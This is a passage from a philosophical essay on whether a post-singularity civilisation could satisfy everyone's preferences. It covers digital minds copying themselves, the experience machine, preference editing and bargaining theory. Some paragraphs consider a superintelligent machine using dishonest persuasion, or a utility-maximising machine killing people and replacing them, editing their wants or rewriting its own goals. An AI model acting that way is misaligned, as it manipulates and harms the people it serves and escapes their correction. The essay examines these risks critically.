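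Bostrom adds that people's present wishes about children don't maximise the number of their descendants, and that biological evolution takes many generations to change such wishes. Hanson thinks low birth rates are a temporary result of rapid changes in how people live. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he points to the Hutterites, a religious community whose numbers grow much faster than those of the rich societies around it. If a group of 8,000 people doubled every 20 years while everyone else's numbers stayed at eight billion, the group would be as large as the rest of humanity after 400 years and make up 99.9 per cent of all people 200 years later.

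This prediction fails if enough children leave the group. If each couple has eight children but six leave and adopt ordinary habits, the group doesn't grow. Children often reject their parents' way of life, so low birth rates might last a long time among biological humans. But an exact copy starts with all of the original's values, including any desire to make copies. Present birth rates are therefore weak evidence about how digital minds would behave, especially since only a few of them would have to want copies for their number to grow extremely fast.

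Bostrom takes the argument about selection further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Evolution favours whatever helps beings survive and multiply, which may not include things people value, such as play or art. Minds that spent time on these could be outcompeted by minds that put everything into reproduction. He argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which kinds of beings have an advantage.

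### Fixing the list of claimants

Dividing the universe once and for all among the people alive at a certain date, as suggested in the discussion of Nesov's proposal, would keep N fixed. But if people knew the date in advance, those who could make copies would have a reason to make as many as possible before then.

Shulman and Bostrom show how little people might need to reserve for themselves. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent, someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary people might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything. One ten-thousandth of the reachable universe's starlight, divided among eight billion people, would give each the output of about 1.25 million Suns. The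 woman who wants a long life would hardly notice the loss, but the collector would lose 99.99 per cent of her stars.

The list would leave out minds that might be exactly like those of the people on it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle under which two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A rule that gave the original lawyer a galaxy and her copy nothing would be hard to reconcile with this principle. The copy's wishes would also be as real as the lawyer's, so fixing the list would satisfy everyone only if "everyone" excluded the copy.

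### Paying for new minds from the creator's share

A rule could instead require anyone who creates a new mind to provide for it out of their own resources. Suppose two neighbours each start with 100 billion stars. The first has no descendants. The second makes a copy of himself and gives it half his stars, and every member of his family does the same once in each generation. After 37 generations, his family has 137 billion members with less than one star each, while the first neighbour still has 100 billion. The rule protects the first neighbour from other people's choices, but the descendants still have less because of decisions they had no part in.

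The rule works better if the law also requires every new mind to receive a minimum endowment, such as the 99 million watts that would satisfy the woman to 99 per cent. One person's equal share of the Sun's output could then support about 500 million minds at once. That would be plenty for almost anyone who wants a large family, although a family that doubled every 30 years would reach the limit in less than 900 years. Someone who wanted as many copies as possible would remain unsatisfied.

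Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept such restrictions if humans could reproduce that quickly. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably issue a limited number of permits or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies, so that nobody could win an election by making more voters. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory.

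### Who could enforce a limit

An agreement to limit reproduction would need enforcement, because the people who broke it would soon outnumber those who kept it. If one person in a billion ignored the limit and their family doubled in size every year, that family would outnumber everyone else after about 30 years.

A single world authority might do this while everyone still lived near Earth, but Hanson argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that its power over distant settlers wouldn't last. While technology at the centre is still improving, faster ships can catch settlers who left earlier and broke the rules. Once progress slows, no one can catch settlers who have a head start and are moving almost as fast as light. The fastest groups then claim the best sites and send out the next ships, so each stage selects for settlers who spend as little as possible on anything except expansion.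 Hanson expects life at this frontier to be as hard as it is for most wild animals, although he thinks the settlers could still find happiness in it. He presents this as a possibility, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

Any limit would therefore have to be set before the first ships left, and enforced either by an authority that travelled with them or by designing the settlers to obey it. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether people with good values could compete with "locust-like" beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over such competition, though that control could become oppressive or prevent later improvements.

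A reader replied that Carlsmith might be overestimating the danger. The reader thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value. If defence is easier, the first people to settle a galaxy could keep it without controlling how fast anyone else multiplies. But this would not help minds in a neighbouring galaxy who were poor because their creators had made too many of them.

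## Changing the wants, or only seeming to satisfy them

If a civilisation cannot meet two conflicting wishes by rearranging the world, it can only make people believe that the world is as they want it, or change what they want.

Let w be the world as it is, b the world as a person believes it to be, and U that person's utility function. U(w) measures how fully the person's preferences are fulfilled. How satisfied the person feels depends mostly on U(b), since people can't be pleased or upset by things they don't know about. Ordinary progress improves w. Deception changes b but not w. Editing the person's preferences replaces U with a function that gives the existing world a high score.

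Suppose the neighbour moves abroad and hears a false rumour that builders have filled his valley with houses. His preference for a quiet valley is still fulfilled, but he is miserable. Now suppose that builders really do move in, while machines send him forged pictures of an empty valley. He is content, though the truth would horrify him, and his preference is not fulfilled. If the machines instead altered his brain so that he loved housing estates, he would be content, his new preference would be fulfilled, and learning the truth would delight him.

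### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone inside it could feel that they were writing a great poem, or loving and being loved in return, although none of this would be happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version in which people enter for life and forget that they entered. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Most people refuse, and many philosophers took this as proof that people want more than pleasant feelings.

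The machine fully satisfies someone who wants only the experiences. If everyone were like that, giving each person a private machine would satisfy everyone at once, and each of the rival pianists could feel like the most admired pianist alive. For someone who wants what they experience to be real, the machine raises only U(b). It therefore matters how many people would accept the machine.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. He then asks if you would like to be unplugged. The table compares the answers to several versions.

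| Choice | Who answered | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine, or stay in reality | 79 students (Weijers) | 84% |
| Leave the machine for a worse real life | 24 students (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Leave it for a very different real life | Students (De Brigard) | 41% |
| The same, with more stress on starting again | A mixed group in two countries (Smith) | 29% |
| Advise a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | 77 students (Weijers) | 45% |

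The usual explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *REALITY DOESN'T MATTER*, adds that people may be avoiding risk. The 13 per cent is weak evidence for either explanation, because it comes from only 24 people, in a scenario where reaching reality meant giving up a better life. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine also meant losing one's friends. Weijers's question about the stranger is a fairer test. In an earlier run, 60 per cent of students said that a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine should connect, against 48 per cent for a stranger who had not. The gap fell just short of statistical significance.

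In Weijers's study, about a third of the people who rejected the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that it would break down.

Attachment to the status quo is a distortion to remove when theorizing about what makes a life go well. But a machine that has to satisfy people's preferences can't dismiss it so easily, because wanting to keep one's present life and friends is itself a preference.

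People also seem to object more to a false world than to artificial pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people were willing to accept the machine, but 53 per cent were willing to take a pill that improved their feelings without changing what they perceived. Pills are more familiar than brain machines, which may explain part of the difference. In another study, more than 90 per cent said that a stranger offered two equally pleasant lives should choose the real one, but they could not answer that the two were equally good. Someone who values reality only when choosing between equally pleasant lives would get almost everything she wants from a perfect simulation.

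### What a virtual world can provide

A virtual world can fulfil some wishes outright, because they are wishes for an experience or activity that the simulation can supply. A person who wants to watch the sun rise over mountains of purple glass can do so. Exploring a strange city is still exploring if a computer generates the streets, and a chess game on a virtual board is a real chess game.

But a simulation, however convincing, cannot satisfy wishes about the world outside it. The neighbour wants the actual valley to stay quiet, and the doctor wants nobody anywhere to suffer. A simulation can only make them think they have succeeded.

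Whether a virtual world can satisfy wishes about other people depends on whether other people are in it. If a thousand people knowingly share a virtual city, their friendships are real and nobody is deceived. The pianist could win their sincere admiration, but if she and her rival both want to be admired the most, only one of them can succeed. A private world avoids this conflict, but it contains none of the people whose admiration she wants.

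Wishes for achievement and adventure are harder to classify. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, suggests that someone tired of bliss could spend a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769 with little or no memory of any other life. This would fulfil a wish to command armies only if the soldiers were conscious, in which case some of them would die for his adventure. Otherwise he would never have commanded anyone, although a person who wanted only the strategy and the excitement might not mind.

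### Simulated admirers

The pianist could also have admirers made for her. If they have no minds, they can fill a concert hall and applaud, but nobody admires her. To feel satisfied, she would have to be deceived about this or not care. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Bostrom, the host says that talking to AIs would mean much less to him if they weren't conscious. Bostrom replies that people might stop thinking about the question once they got used to talking to them. He may be right about how people would feel, but a pianist who wanted to be admired would still not have what she wanted.

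If the admirers do have minds, their admiration is real, and they can run on little power. Ten thousand of them, each using 20 watts like a human brain, would need 200,000 watts. Providing that many for each of eight billion people would take about one part in 250 billion of the Sun's output.

But that would create 80 trillion new minds, each with its own wants, so premise 5 would be false. If designers gave them the human wish for status, they would compete for rank, and most would lose. The designers could instead build minds that want only to hear the pianist play. These would be easy to satisfy, but she might not value their admiration if they could not withhold it, and if they could, they might prefer her rival.

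Private audiences also don't settle who is the most admired pianist alive, because if one pianist has 10,000 conscious admirers, another can request 10,001. Private audiences work only for a pianist who would be happy to be the most admired among the people she meets.

### Adaptation, persuasion and editing

People often change their wants without help from machines. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to describe preferences that people unconsciously adapt to what they can get. A man with no chance of becoming a pianist may come to find fame ridiculous. If he once rated fame 1 and obscurity 0, and now rates obscurity 1, he has gone from completely unsatisfied to completely satisfied without receiving anything. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics tried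 to do.

Adaptation makes it harder to predict what people would want after a singularity. Some of the people who chose modest prizes in Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery may have learned not to want what they never expected to have. Their wants could grow once they could have those things.

People can change each other's preferences by persuasion. One of Phil Goetz's readers said he often persuades others to find happiness in games that everyone can win. He trusted humans to do this, but did not want a machine to do it to people all over the world. An honest argument still works after the persuader has revealed their motives and the listener has checked the facts. A machine far cleverer than its listeners could use whatever argument worked, honest or not, and they might be unable to tell which it was.

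The most direct method is to edit the brain. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which human nature has become "fully malleable". He uses the word "autopotency", which *New Book Summary* explains as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. With this ability, the pianist could delete her ambition.

### Goetz's objection to correcting values

Goetz argued that a machine built to serve people's values should not correct them. He considered the reply that people who chase status have merely fallen into a bad habit and could learn to treat status as a means to other things. He said he might agree, but that a machine that re-educated them would still be a bad one. Designers want such a machine to keep its goals fixed so that it goes on serving human goals, but this safeguard is pointless if the machine may first rewrite those human goals. Anyone who says that the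 wish for status isn't one of a person's deepest goals must also explain how the machine should recognise the ones that are.

The machine therefore cannot satisfy everyone if it leaves the wish for status alone, but if it removes the wish, it has stopped serving the people who had it.

Goetz also rejected giving everybody the sensation of high status. He argued that if consciousness is a product of computation, then only the formal structure of a value matters, and removing its competitive part would destroy the value. This argument works better against editing people's values than against deceiving people. A pianist's brain could perform the same computation in front of a real crowd and a fake one, so she could keep her competitive value and mistakenly feel that she had won.

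The best reply to Goetz is that people may want to lose some of their wants. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so a machine that removes his hatred at his request is serving his values. One participant in a discussion of a related essay by Wei Dai pointed out that there are far more books about resisting temptation than about being happy while fat or poor, and inferred that people who could edit themselves would mostly strengthen their long-term goals. This is only weak evidence, because following a diet book is much harder than pressing a button.

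Voluntary editing would resolve fewer conflicts than forced editing. Suppose two pianists each care only about becoming the most admired, and each has an even chance, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. If one deletes her ambition and stops competing, her expected utility, judged by her original preferences, falls to 0, while her rival's rises to 1. Each would therefore prefer that the other do it. A pianist might agree to the edit if ambition made her unhappy and she also cared about that, or if her rival offered her something else she wanted.

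The altruist has a different reason to refuse. He uses his galaxies for happy beings because he cares about those beings. If he edited himself to care only about stamps, he might fill the galaxies with stamps, which would be a disaster by his current values. Unlike losing a craving, which can leave a person better off by their own standards, losing a moral aim usually makes that aim less likely to be achieved.

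### Who should judge an edit

An edit can look good or bad depending on which preferences we use to judge it. Another participant in the discussion of Dai's essay described a friend who had been addicted to heroin. The friend knew he was failing out of school and slowly dying, but he didn't care as long as he had the drug. He stopped after running out of money, nearly dying, and receiving medication and treatment in an institution.

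Suppose that an addict like him resists treatment but is glad of it afterwards.

| Change | By his wants before it | By his wants after it |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming addicted | Worse | Better |
| Being cured | Worse | Better |

If only his later wants count, becoming addicted was an improvement, and if only his earlier wants count, avoiding the cure was too. Requiring each change to satisfy both sets of wants would have prevented the addiction, but once he was addicted, it would also have blocked the cure and let him die.

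The preferences a person had before the change are still the better starting point. Approval afterwards proves nothing by itself, because a competent editor can always produce it. But the earlier preferences should include what people want to want. If the addict wishes in calmer moments that he could stop, treating him serves a preference he already has. A reversible trial would also help. The pianist could live without ambition for a year, get it back, and then decide with both experiences in mind.

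Even if she approves each change, the changes could add up to one she would never have agreed to. If the pianist reduces her desire for fame by 10 per cent every year, and is happy with each step both before and after it, less than 1 per cent of the desire remains after 44 years. To prevent this, she could require each edit to satisfy her original preferences as well as her latest ones, but she would then be less able to learn from experience.

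The same difficulty arises without any brain editing. *Book Review* discusses mountains where machines have agreed not to rescue anyone, so climbing them carries a real risk of death. A climber who falls into a crevasse may shout that he regrets his choice. Rescuing him would give him what he wants now, but it would remove the danger that he and other climbers came for. *Book Review* suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand and leaves open whether the law should allow zones without one.

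### A perfect score in any world

If a machine could edit people's preferences without restriction, it could easily satisfy everyone at once. It could leave the world, w, as it is and give each person a new utility function for which U(w) = 1. This would work even if the world were a prison. Only the editing would require energy, so the argument from abundance would no longer depend on large shares, limited wants or a fixed population.

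The easiest version would be to make everyone permanently blissful and unconcerned about anything else. Few people want this now, though everyone would approve of it once their wants had been changed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 5.3 per cent of participants in a study at a Chinese university said that a world in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine for pure pleasure would be a good future to aim for.

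Wei Dai shows in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* that a machine could do this even if its designers meant well. If they told it to maximise the total utility of whoever exists in the world it creates, it might kill everyone and replace them with people who are easier to please, or persuade the living to be happy with things as they are.

The designers could instead program the machine to count only people who exist when it makes a decision. The people it counts would then change with births and deaths. If today's population wants galaxies left wild and the next will want cities, the machine can predict that it will later undo its work. By its present goals, it should rewrite itself to keep counting only the people alive today. Dai doubts that utilitarians would want the whole future to depend on whoever was alive when the machine did this.

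Dai mentions a proposal by Robin Hanson to count everyone, including people who lived in the past and people who could exist but never will. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each of them gets. A reader noted that if every logically possible utility function got equal weight, they would cancel out, because each function has an exact opposite.

A high satisfaction score shows only that the world matches people's wants. It is a sign of success if the attempt to satisfy those wants didn't shape them, or if people changed them for reasons they accepted. Anyone who claims that everyone is 99 per cent satisfied should specify which preferences they are counting and how people came to have them.

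### Choosing what to want

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about lives in which people could make such choices for themselves. The book assumes that technology has solved practical problems and that machines can do almost anything better than people can. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that the effects would go beyond the loss of jobs. Exercise would be unnecessary if tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, as would study if machines could put knowledge directly into their brains.

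Even in this world, two billionaires could not both own the biggest yacht, as Bostrom says in the Clearer Thinking interview. But people could adopt new goals. Golfers already do this when they decide to get a ball into 18 holes using only clubs. Carrying the ball to each hole would be easier, but the restriction is part of the goal. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. A machine can't fulfil such a goal for the golfer, however capable it is, and the golfer may fail. People who could make themselves content with anything might choose wants they are not certain to satisfy, because they enjoy the pursuit.

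Goals can also come from other people. If Ana wants Ben's preferences to be satisfied, and Ben wants Ana to write his wedding speech herself, no machine can write it for her. Traditions that require people to take part in person work similarly. *Book Review* finds some of these goals gimmicky, such as climbing Everest because a friend has pledged to be sad otherwise. It also doubts that sport would stay exciting if computers could predict the exact maximum each weightlifter would ever lift.

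Editing could help with boredom. A person who had lived for a billion years might run out of art that interested her. Bostrom suggests that she could then adjust what she found interesting, so that she noticed finer differences. This resembles the trivial solution, since it changes the person instead of the art. But she would choose it herself, and it would serve her existing wish to keep enjoying art.

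People who can choose their wants cannot decide between them by asking which could be satisfied, because many different sets could be. Bostrom turns to other values, including pleasure, beauty and meaning. He argues that great pleasure might make up for a loss of purpose, and that loving and appreciating what is good could make a life meaningful even if that life produced nothing useful. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these values against one another, which people would need to do to know whether gaining some was worth losing others.

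Hanson's more basic objection, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, is that the book reflects the values of academics in rich Western societies and offers little to people who care about honour, conquering their enemies or leaving many descendants. Those people could edit themselves too, but they would start from the wants they already have, and they may see no reason to replace them with a desire to play golf.

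## Adding up and dividing when not everyone can have everything

People who keep conflicting wants can't all be satisfied, so somebody has to decide who will fall short and by how much. Two people are enough to show how the main rules for deciding this differ. Ann and Ben have 100 units of resources to divide. Ten units would satisfy Ann completely, and each of those ten takes her a tenth of the way. Ben's preferences are linear, so only all 100 units would satisfy him completely. If Ann receives a units and Ben receives b, their satisfactions are

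Ann: a/10, up to a maximum of 1

Ben: b/100.

With equal division each gets 50 units, so Ann's satisfaction is 1 and Ben's is 0.5.

### Pareto efficiency

Equal division wastes 40 of Ann's 50 units, because she has no use for more than 10. If she gives those 40 to Ben, his satisfaction rises to 0.9 and hers stays at 1. Economists call a division Pareto-efficient if nobody can become better off by their own preferences without somebody else becoming worse off. Giving Ann 10 units and Ben 90 is efficient, unlike equal division.

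This test doesn't require comparing Ann's gains with Ben's. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng notes that economists can analyse efficiency without such comparisons but need them for questions about equality and distribution.

The test also leaves too many options. Every division that uses all 100 units and gives Ann no more than ten is efficient. That includes giving Ben everything, because he would lose something if he gave Ann even one unit. A world in which one collector owns every star is also efficient if she would miss each of them. Nor does the test rank giving Ben everything above the wasteful equal division, because Ann prefers the equal division.

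### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published a theorem that seems to narrow the choice. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people, with three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
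- The overall ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are for the group, satisfies them too.
- If A is at least as good as B for everyone, then A is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities can represent the overall ranking:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where every weight is positive.

To see why, suppose a coin toss gives Ann ten units and Ben 90 on heads, and gives Ben everything on tails. Ann's expected satisfaction is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.95. A guaranteed five units for Ann and 95 for Ben would give them the same satisfaction, so both are indifferent between the toss and that division. The third premise then implies that the two are equally good overall. The second implies that the toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so the value of the guaranteed division must be exactly halfway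 between theirs. The same reasoning applies to every possible gamble, so overall value can change only linearly with each person's utility, and only a weighted sum has this property.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Each of the first ten units Ann gets adds w₁/10 to the total, while each unit Ben gets adds w₂/100. With equal weights of 1, the total is largest, at 1.9, when Ann has ten units and Ben has 90. If Ben's weight is more than ten times Ann's, he gets everything. If it is exactly ten times as large, all efficient divisions tie. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted version of utilitarianism, whereas utilitarians had hoped for a proof that everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

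Critics have also attacked the premises. Suppose it would be equally good overall whichever of the two rival pianists became the most admired. The second premise then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a toss seems better, because it gives both a fair chance. The third premise is doubtful when people are mistaken about the facts. Two people may both welcome a large bet because each feels sure of winning, but their agreement is a poor reason to think the bet is good for them as a group.

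The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the separate problem that a utility function based on gambles may not measure wellbeing. Ben's choices between gambles make his utility linear, but he might still say that the first 50 units would improve his life more than the second 50. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to choose this one. This reply is convincing for a question about satisfying preferences, because the aim is to give people what they want, and their choices between gambles are a reasonable measure of how much they want it. Neither argument determines how much weight each person's utility should get.

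### Why there is no common unit

The weights are hard to settle because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Ben's utility could be written as b instead of b/100 without changing any of his choices. Each unit he receives would then add 1 to the sum, while each unit Ann receives would still add 0.1. Maximizing the sum would therefore mean giving Ben everything, although nothing about him has changed.

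Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing levels of utility ("Ann is better off than Ben") from comparing differences ("Ann would gain more from this than Ben would"). Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert compares differences, and anyone who wants the largest total utility must do the same. Comparing levels matters to those who give priority to the worst-off, as the philosopher John Rawls did.

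Giving priority to the worst-off means making the lower of the two satisfactions as high as possible. This happens when a/10 = (100 − a)/100, which gives Ann about 9.1 units, Ben about 90.9, and both a satisfaction of about 0.91. Compared with the largest sum, Ann loses nine percentage points and Ben gains less than one. Someone who cares most about the worst-off may accept that loss, but only if 0.91 represents the same level of satisfaction for both people. If Ben's scale is instead one point per unit, he is better off than Ann as soon as he has more than one unit, so the same rule gives her the full ten.

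Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it. On the 0-to-1 scales, someone with an even chance of being Ann or Ben can expect 0.95 from the division with the largest sum and 0.91 from the more equal one. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the higher average, whereas Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position. In both cases, the people choosing must already know how being Ann compares with being Ben.

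### Three ways to supply a unit

The simplest proposal, the zero-one rule, sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. It gives Ann 10 units and Ben 90. But it gives people with slight preferences the same range as people with intense ones. If Ann's best and worst worlds differ only in the colour of a distant star, which she hardly cares about, while someone tortures Ben in his worst world, the rule counts both differences as 1.

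The zero-one rule also rewards lying. Suppose Ben claims that 99 units would satisfy him completely and that anything less is worthless to him. The sum would then be 1.1 if he got 99 units and Ann got one, but only 1 if Ann got ten, so the rule would give him 99 units instead of 90. Machines that could read minds might catch him, but if he could edit his own preferences, he could make the claim true.

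In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord tentatively prefer to scale each person's utilities to have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They aim to give everyone an equal say. Someone who exaggerates by rating every outcome either 0 or 1 increases their variance, so the scaling shrinks their numbers.

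The variance depends on which outcomes people include and how likely they consider each one. If Ann and Ben treat every division of the 100 units as equally likely, equalizing the variances gives Ann ten units and Ben 90. If they include only the efficient divisions, each of the first ten units counts exactly as much for Ann as for Ben, so all the efficient divisions have the same sum.

| How the utilities are scaled | Value of one unit to Ann (first ten) | Value of one unit to Ben | Division with the largest sum |
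|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Ann 10, Ben 90 |
| Ann from 0 to 1, Ben one point per unit | 0.1 | 1 | Ann 0, Ben 100 |
| Equal variance over all divisions | 0.57 | 0.035 | Ann 10, Ben 90 |
| Equal variance over efficient divisions | 0.35 | 0.35 | All efficient divisions tie |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would include every choice that might arise, weighted by its probability, because rescaling for each choice separately can lead to circular recommendations. They concede that this is much harder to use, since people rarely know where one outcome stands among all possible ones. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense. He adds that no scaling method that leads to efficient outcomes is immune to lying, unless one person's preferences decide everything.

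The third approach relies on shared psychology. Harsanyi argues that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. In principle, one set of psychological laws could therefore predict how satisfied a person with given characteristics would be in a given situation. People do this roughly when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. They make mistakes, but Harsanyi thinks even a mistaken comparison can be meaningful.

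He also describes a case where the method might fail. Some people claim to love a very obscure form of abstract art that does not move him, and he may have no way of telling whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few important decisions depend on these cases. After a singularity, such cases might be common, because a newly designed mind would share neither genes nor a childhood with anyone.

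Ng defends a more specific measure from the economist Francis Edgeworth, which counts the smallest increases in happiness that a person can notice. If Ann passes through 50 noticeable steps on the way to complete satisfaction, and Ben through 200, each unit is worth five steps to her and two to him, so Ann must get her ten units to make the sum as large as possible. If Ben can notice 2,000 steps, each unit is worth 20 steps to him, and he gets everything. It is unclear why finer perception should entitle him to so much more. The measure also leaves out wishes that don't affect how anyone feels, such as the neighbour's wish that his valley stay quiet after his death.

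### The utility monster

If each unit of resources is always worth more to Ben than to Ann, Ben is a utility monster, which Robert Nozick used as an objection to utilitarianism. Maximizing total utility would require everyone else to give him everything. Ann would get nothing, even though a tenth of the resources would satisfy her completely. The digital super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe could be real utility monsters.

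In the discussion of *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, one reader thought people should feed Nozick's utility monster if being it were so wonderful that anyone would accept near-certain misery for a one-in-seven-billion chance of being it. Another reader doubted that such preferences could provide a common unit for comparing how well off people are. Ann may prefer to be Ann and Ben may prefer to be Ben, in which case their preferences would give conflicting answers about who is better off.

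The essay proposes valuing both equality and total utility, with each further increase in either counting for less. A simple formula with a similar effect adds the square roots of people's utilities. If Ben gets one point per unit, this formula gives Ann about 9.1 units instead of none. If Ben were a stronger monster and got 100 points per unit, Ann's share would shrink to about a tenth of a unit, but it would never fall to zero.

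Equalising people's scales also limits the monster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that someone might do this for fairness, even if the monster's preferences really were stronger. That seems a reasonable defence, but it means choosing the scale for the results it gives.

The opposite case is more realistic. Suppose Ann had a severe illness and needed 200 units to be completely satisfied. Each unit would then raise her satisfaction by only 0.005, half as much as it would raise Ben's, so maximizing total satisfaction would mean giving everything to Ben. Maximizing the satisfaction of whoever is less satisfied would instead mean giving Ann two-thirds of the resources, because she needs twice as many units as Ben to be equally satisfied.

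### Two bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory avoids the need for a common unit. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers could expect from an agreement. He measured each person's gain from what they would have without one. He assumed that the result would be efficient, that neither person would do better than the other if their positions were symmetrical, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen would make no difference. Only one rule satisfies these conditions for every choice of units, which is to maximise the product of the two gains:

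(Ann's utility − her utility without a deal) × (Ben's utility − his utility without a deal).

If both get nothing without a deal, giving Ann five units and Ben 95 results in a product of utilities of 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Giving Ann ten units and Ben 90 results in the highest product, 0.9. Measuring Ben's utility at one point per unit would multiply every product by 100 and leave their order unchanged. The choice of utility scale therefore doesn't affect which division has the highest product, though it does determine which has the largest sum.

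In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but this doesn't mean that Bill benefits more, because the two scales have no common unit.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution. They replaced Nash's condition about removing options with the requirement that a person should not lose when their possibilities improve. Under their solution, each person gets the same fraction of the largest gain they could have made. Starting from nothing, Ann and Ben could each reach a satisfaction of at most 1, so both get about 0.91.

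Ruling out options that Nash's solution doesn't select leaves that solution unchanged, but it can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose a law prevents Ben from having more than 90 units. Nash's solution stays the same because it already gave him 90. But the most Ben can now hope for is 0.9, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people the most they can hope for, with ten units for Ann and 90 for Ben. Ben loses almost a unit because of the law, although he was never going to get all 100. People who think that lost opportunities should weaken a claim will find this reasonable, and others will prefer Nash's solution.

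### Why bargaining rewards power

Both solutions depend on what happens if the bargainers disagree. Under Nesov's equal division, each would start with 50 units. Ann would want only 10 of hers and could give Ben the other 40, so she wouldn't need a formula to protect her. The result changes if disagreement would instead lead to a fight in which the winner takes everything.

| If there is no agreement | Nash: Ann's and Ben's units | Kalai–Smorodinsky: Ann's and Ben's units |
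|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 10 and 90 | 9.1 and 90.9 |
| They fight, and Ben has an 80% chance of winning | 10 and 90 | 7.5 and 92.5 |
| They fight, and Ben has a 90% chance of winning | 5.5 and 94.5 | 5.5 and 94.5 |
| They fight, and Ben has a 99% chance of winning | 0.55 and 99.45 | 0.55 and 99.45 |

Ann always does better with the deal than by fighting. When Ben has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the deal raises her expected satisfaction from 0.1 to 0.55, and his only from 0.9 to 0.945. For this reason, Tomasik expects people who want little to benefit most from compromise. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself has a tiny chance of winning the whole universe, but granting her wish would take almost nothing from whoever won.

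Tomasik still thinks deals inevitably reflect power. He returns to the contest between ecologists and animal welfarists, and supposes that the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the two sides fight, the ecologists can expect 80 points out of 100 and the welfarists 20. Under an illustrative formula for which compromises are possible, Nash's solution gives them about 88 and 34. The weaker side gains more from the deal, but it remains far behind solely because it is weaker.

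Advantages other than power also affect how resources are divided. In another of Tomasik's examples, one machine wants paperclips and a rival with half its power wants staples. Dividing the resources by power alone would give the rival a third. If staples can be designed to hold paperclips inside, the rival can demand more than a third in return for including them.

Threats can make the result much worse. Suppose Ben can hurt Ann at no cost to himself, and she considers the injury ten times as bad as complete satisfaction is good. If they both get nothing and Ben hurts Ann unless they agree, the starting point is −10 for her and 0 for him. The product of their gains is now 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 if Ann gets ten units and Ben gets 90, but 10 × 1 = 10 if Ben gets everything. Nash's formula therefore gives Ann nothing, and her escape from injury counts as her gain. Nash excluded such cases in 1950 by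 assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. Anyone who uses his formula as a standard of fairness needs that assumption, or some other reason to consider the starting point fair.

Larger groups are harder still, because some members could make a separate deal and leave the rest out. Tomasik lists three proposals for extending the theory to more than two parties. They can lead to different divisions, so billions of people would first have to agree on which one to use.

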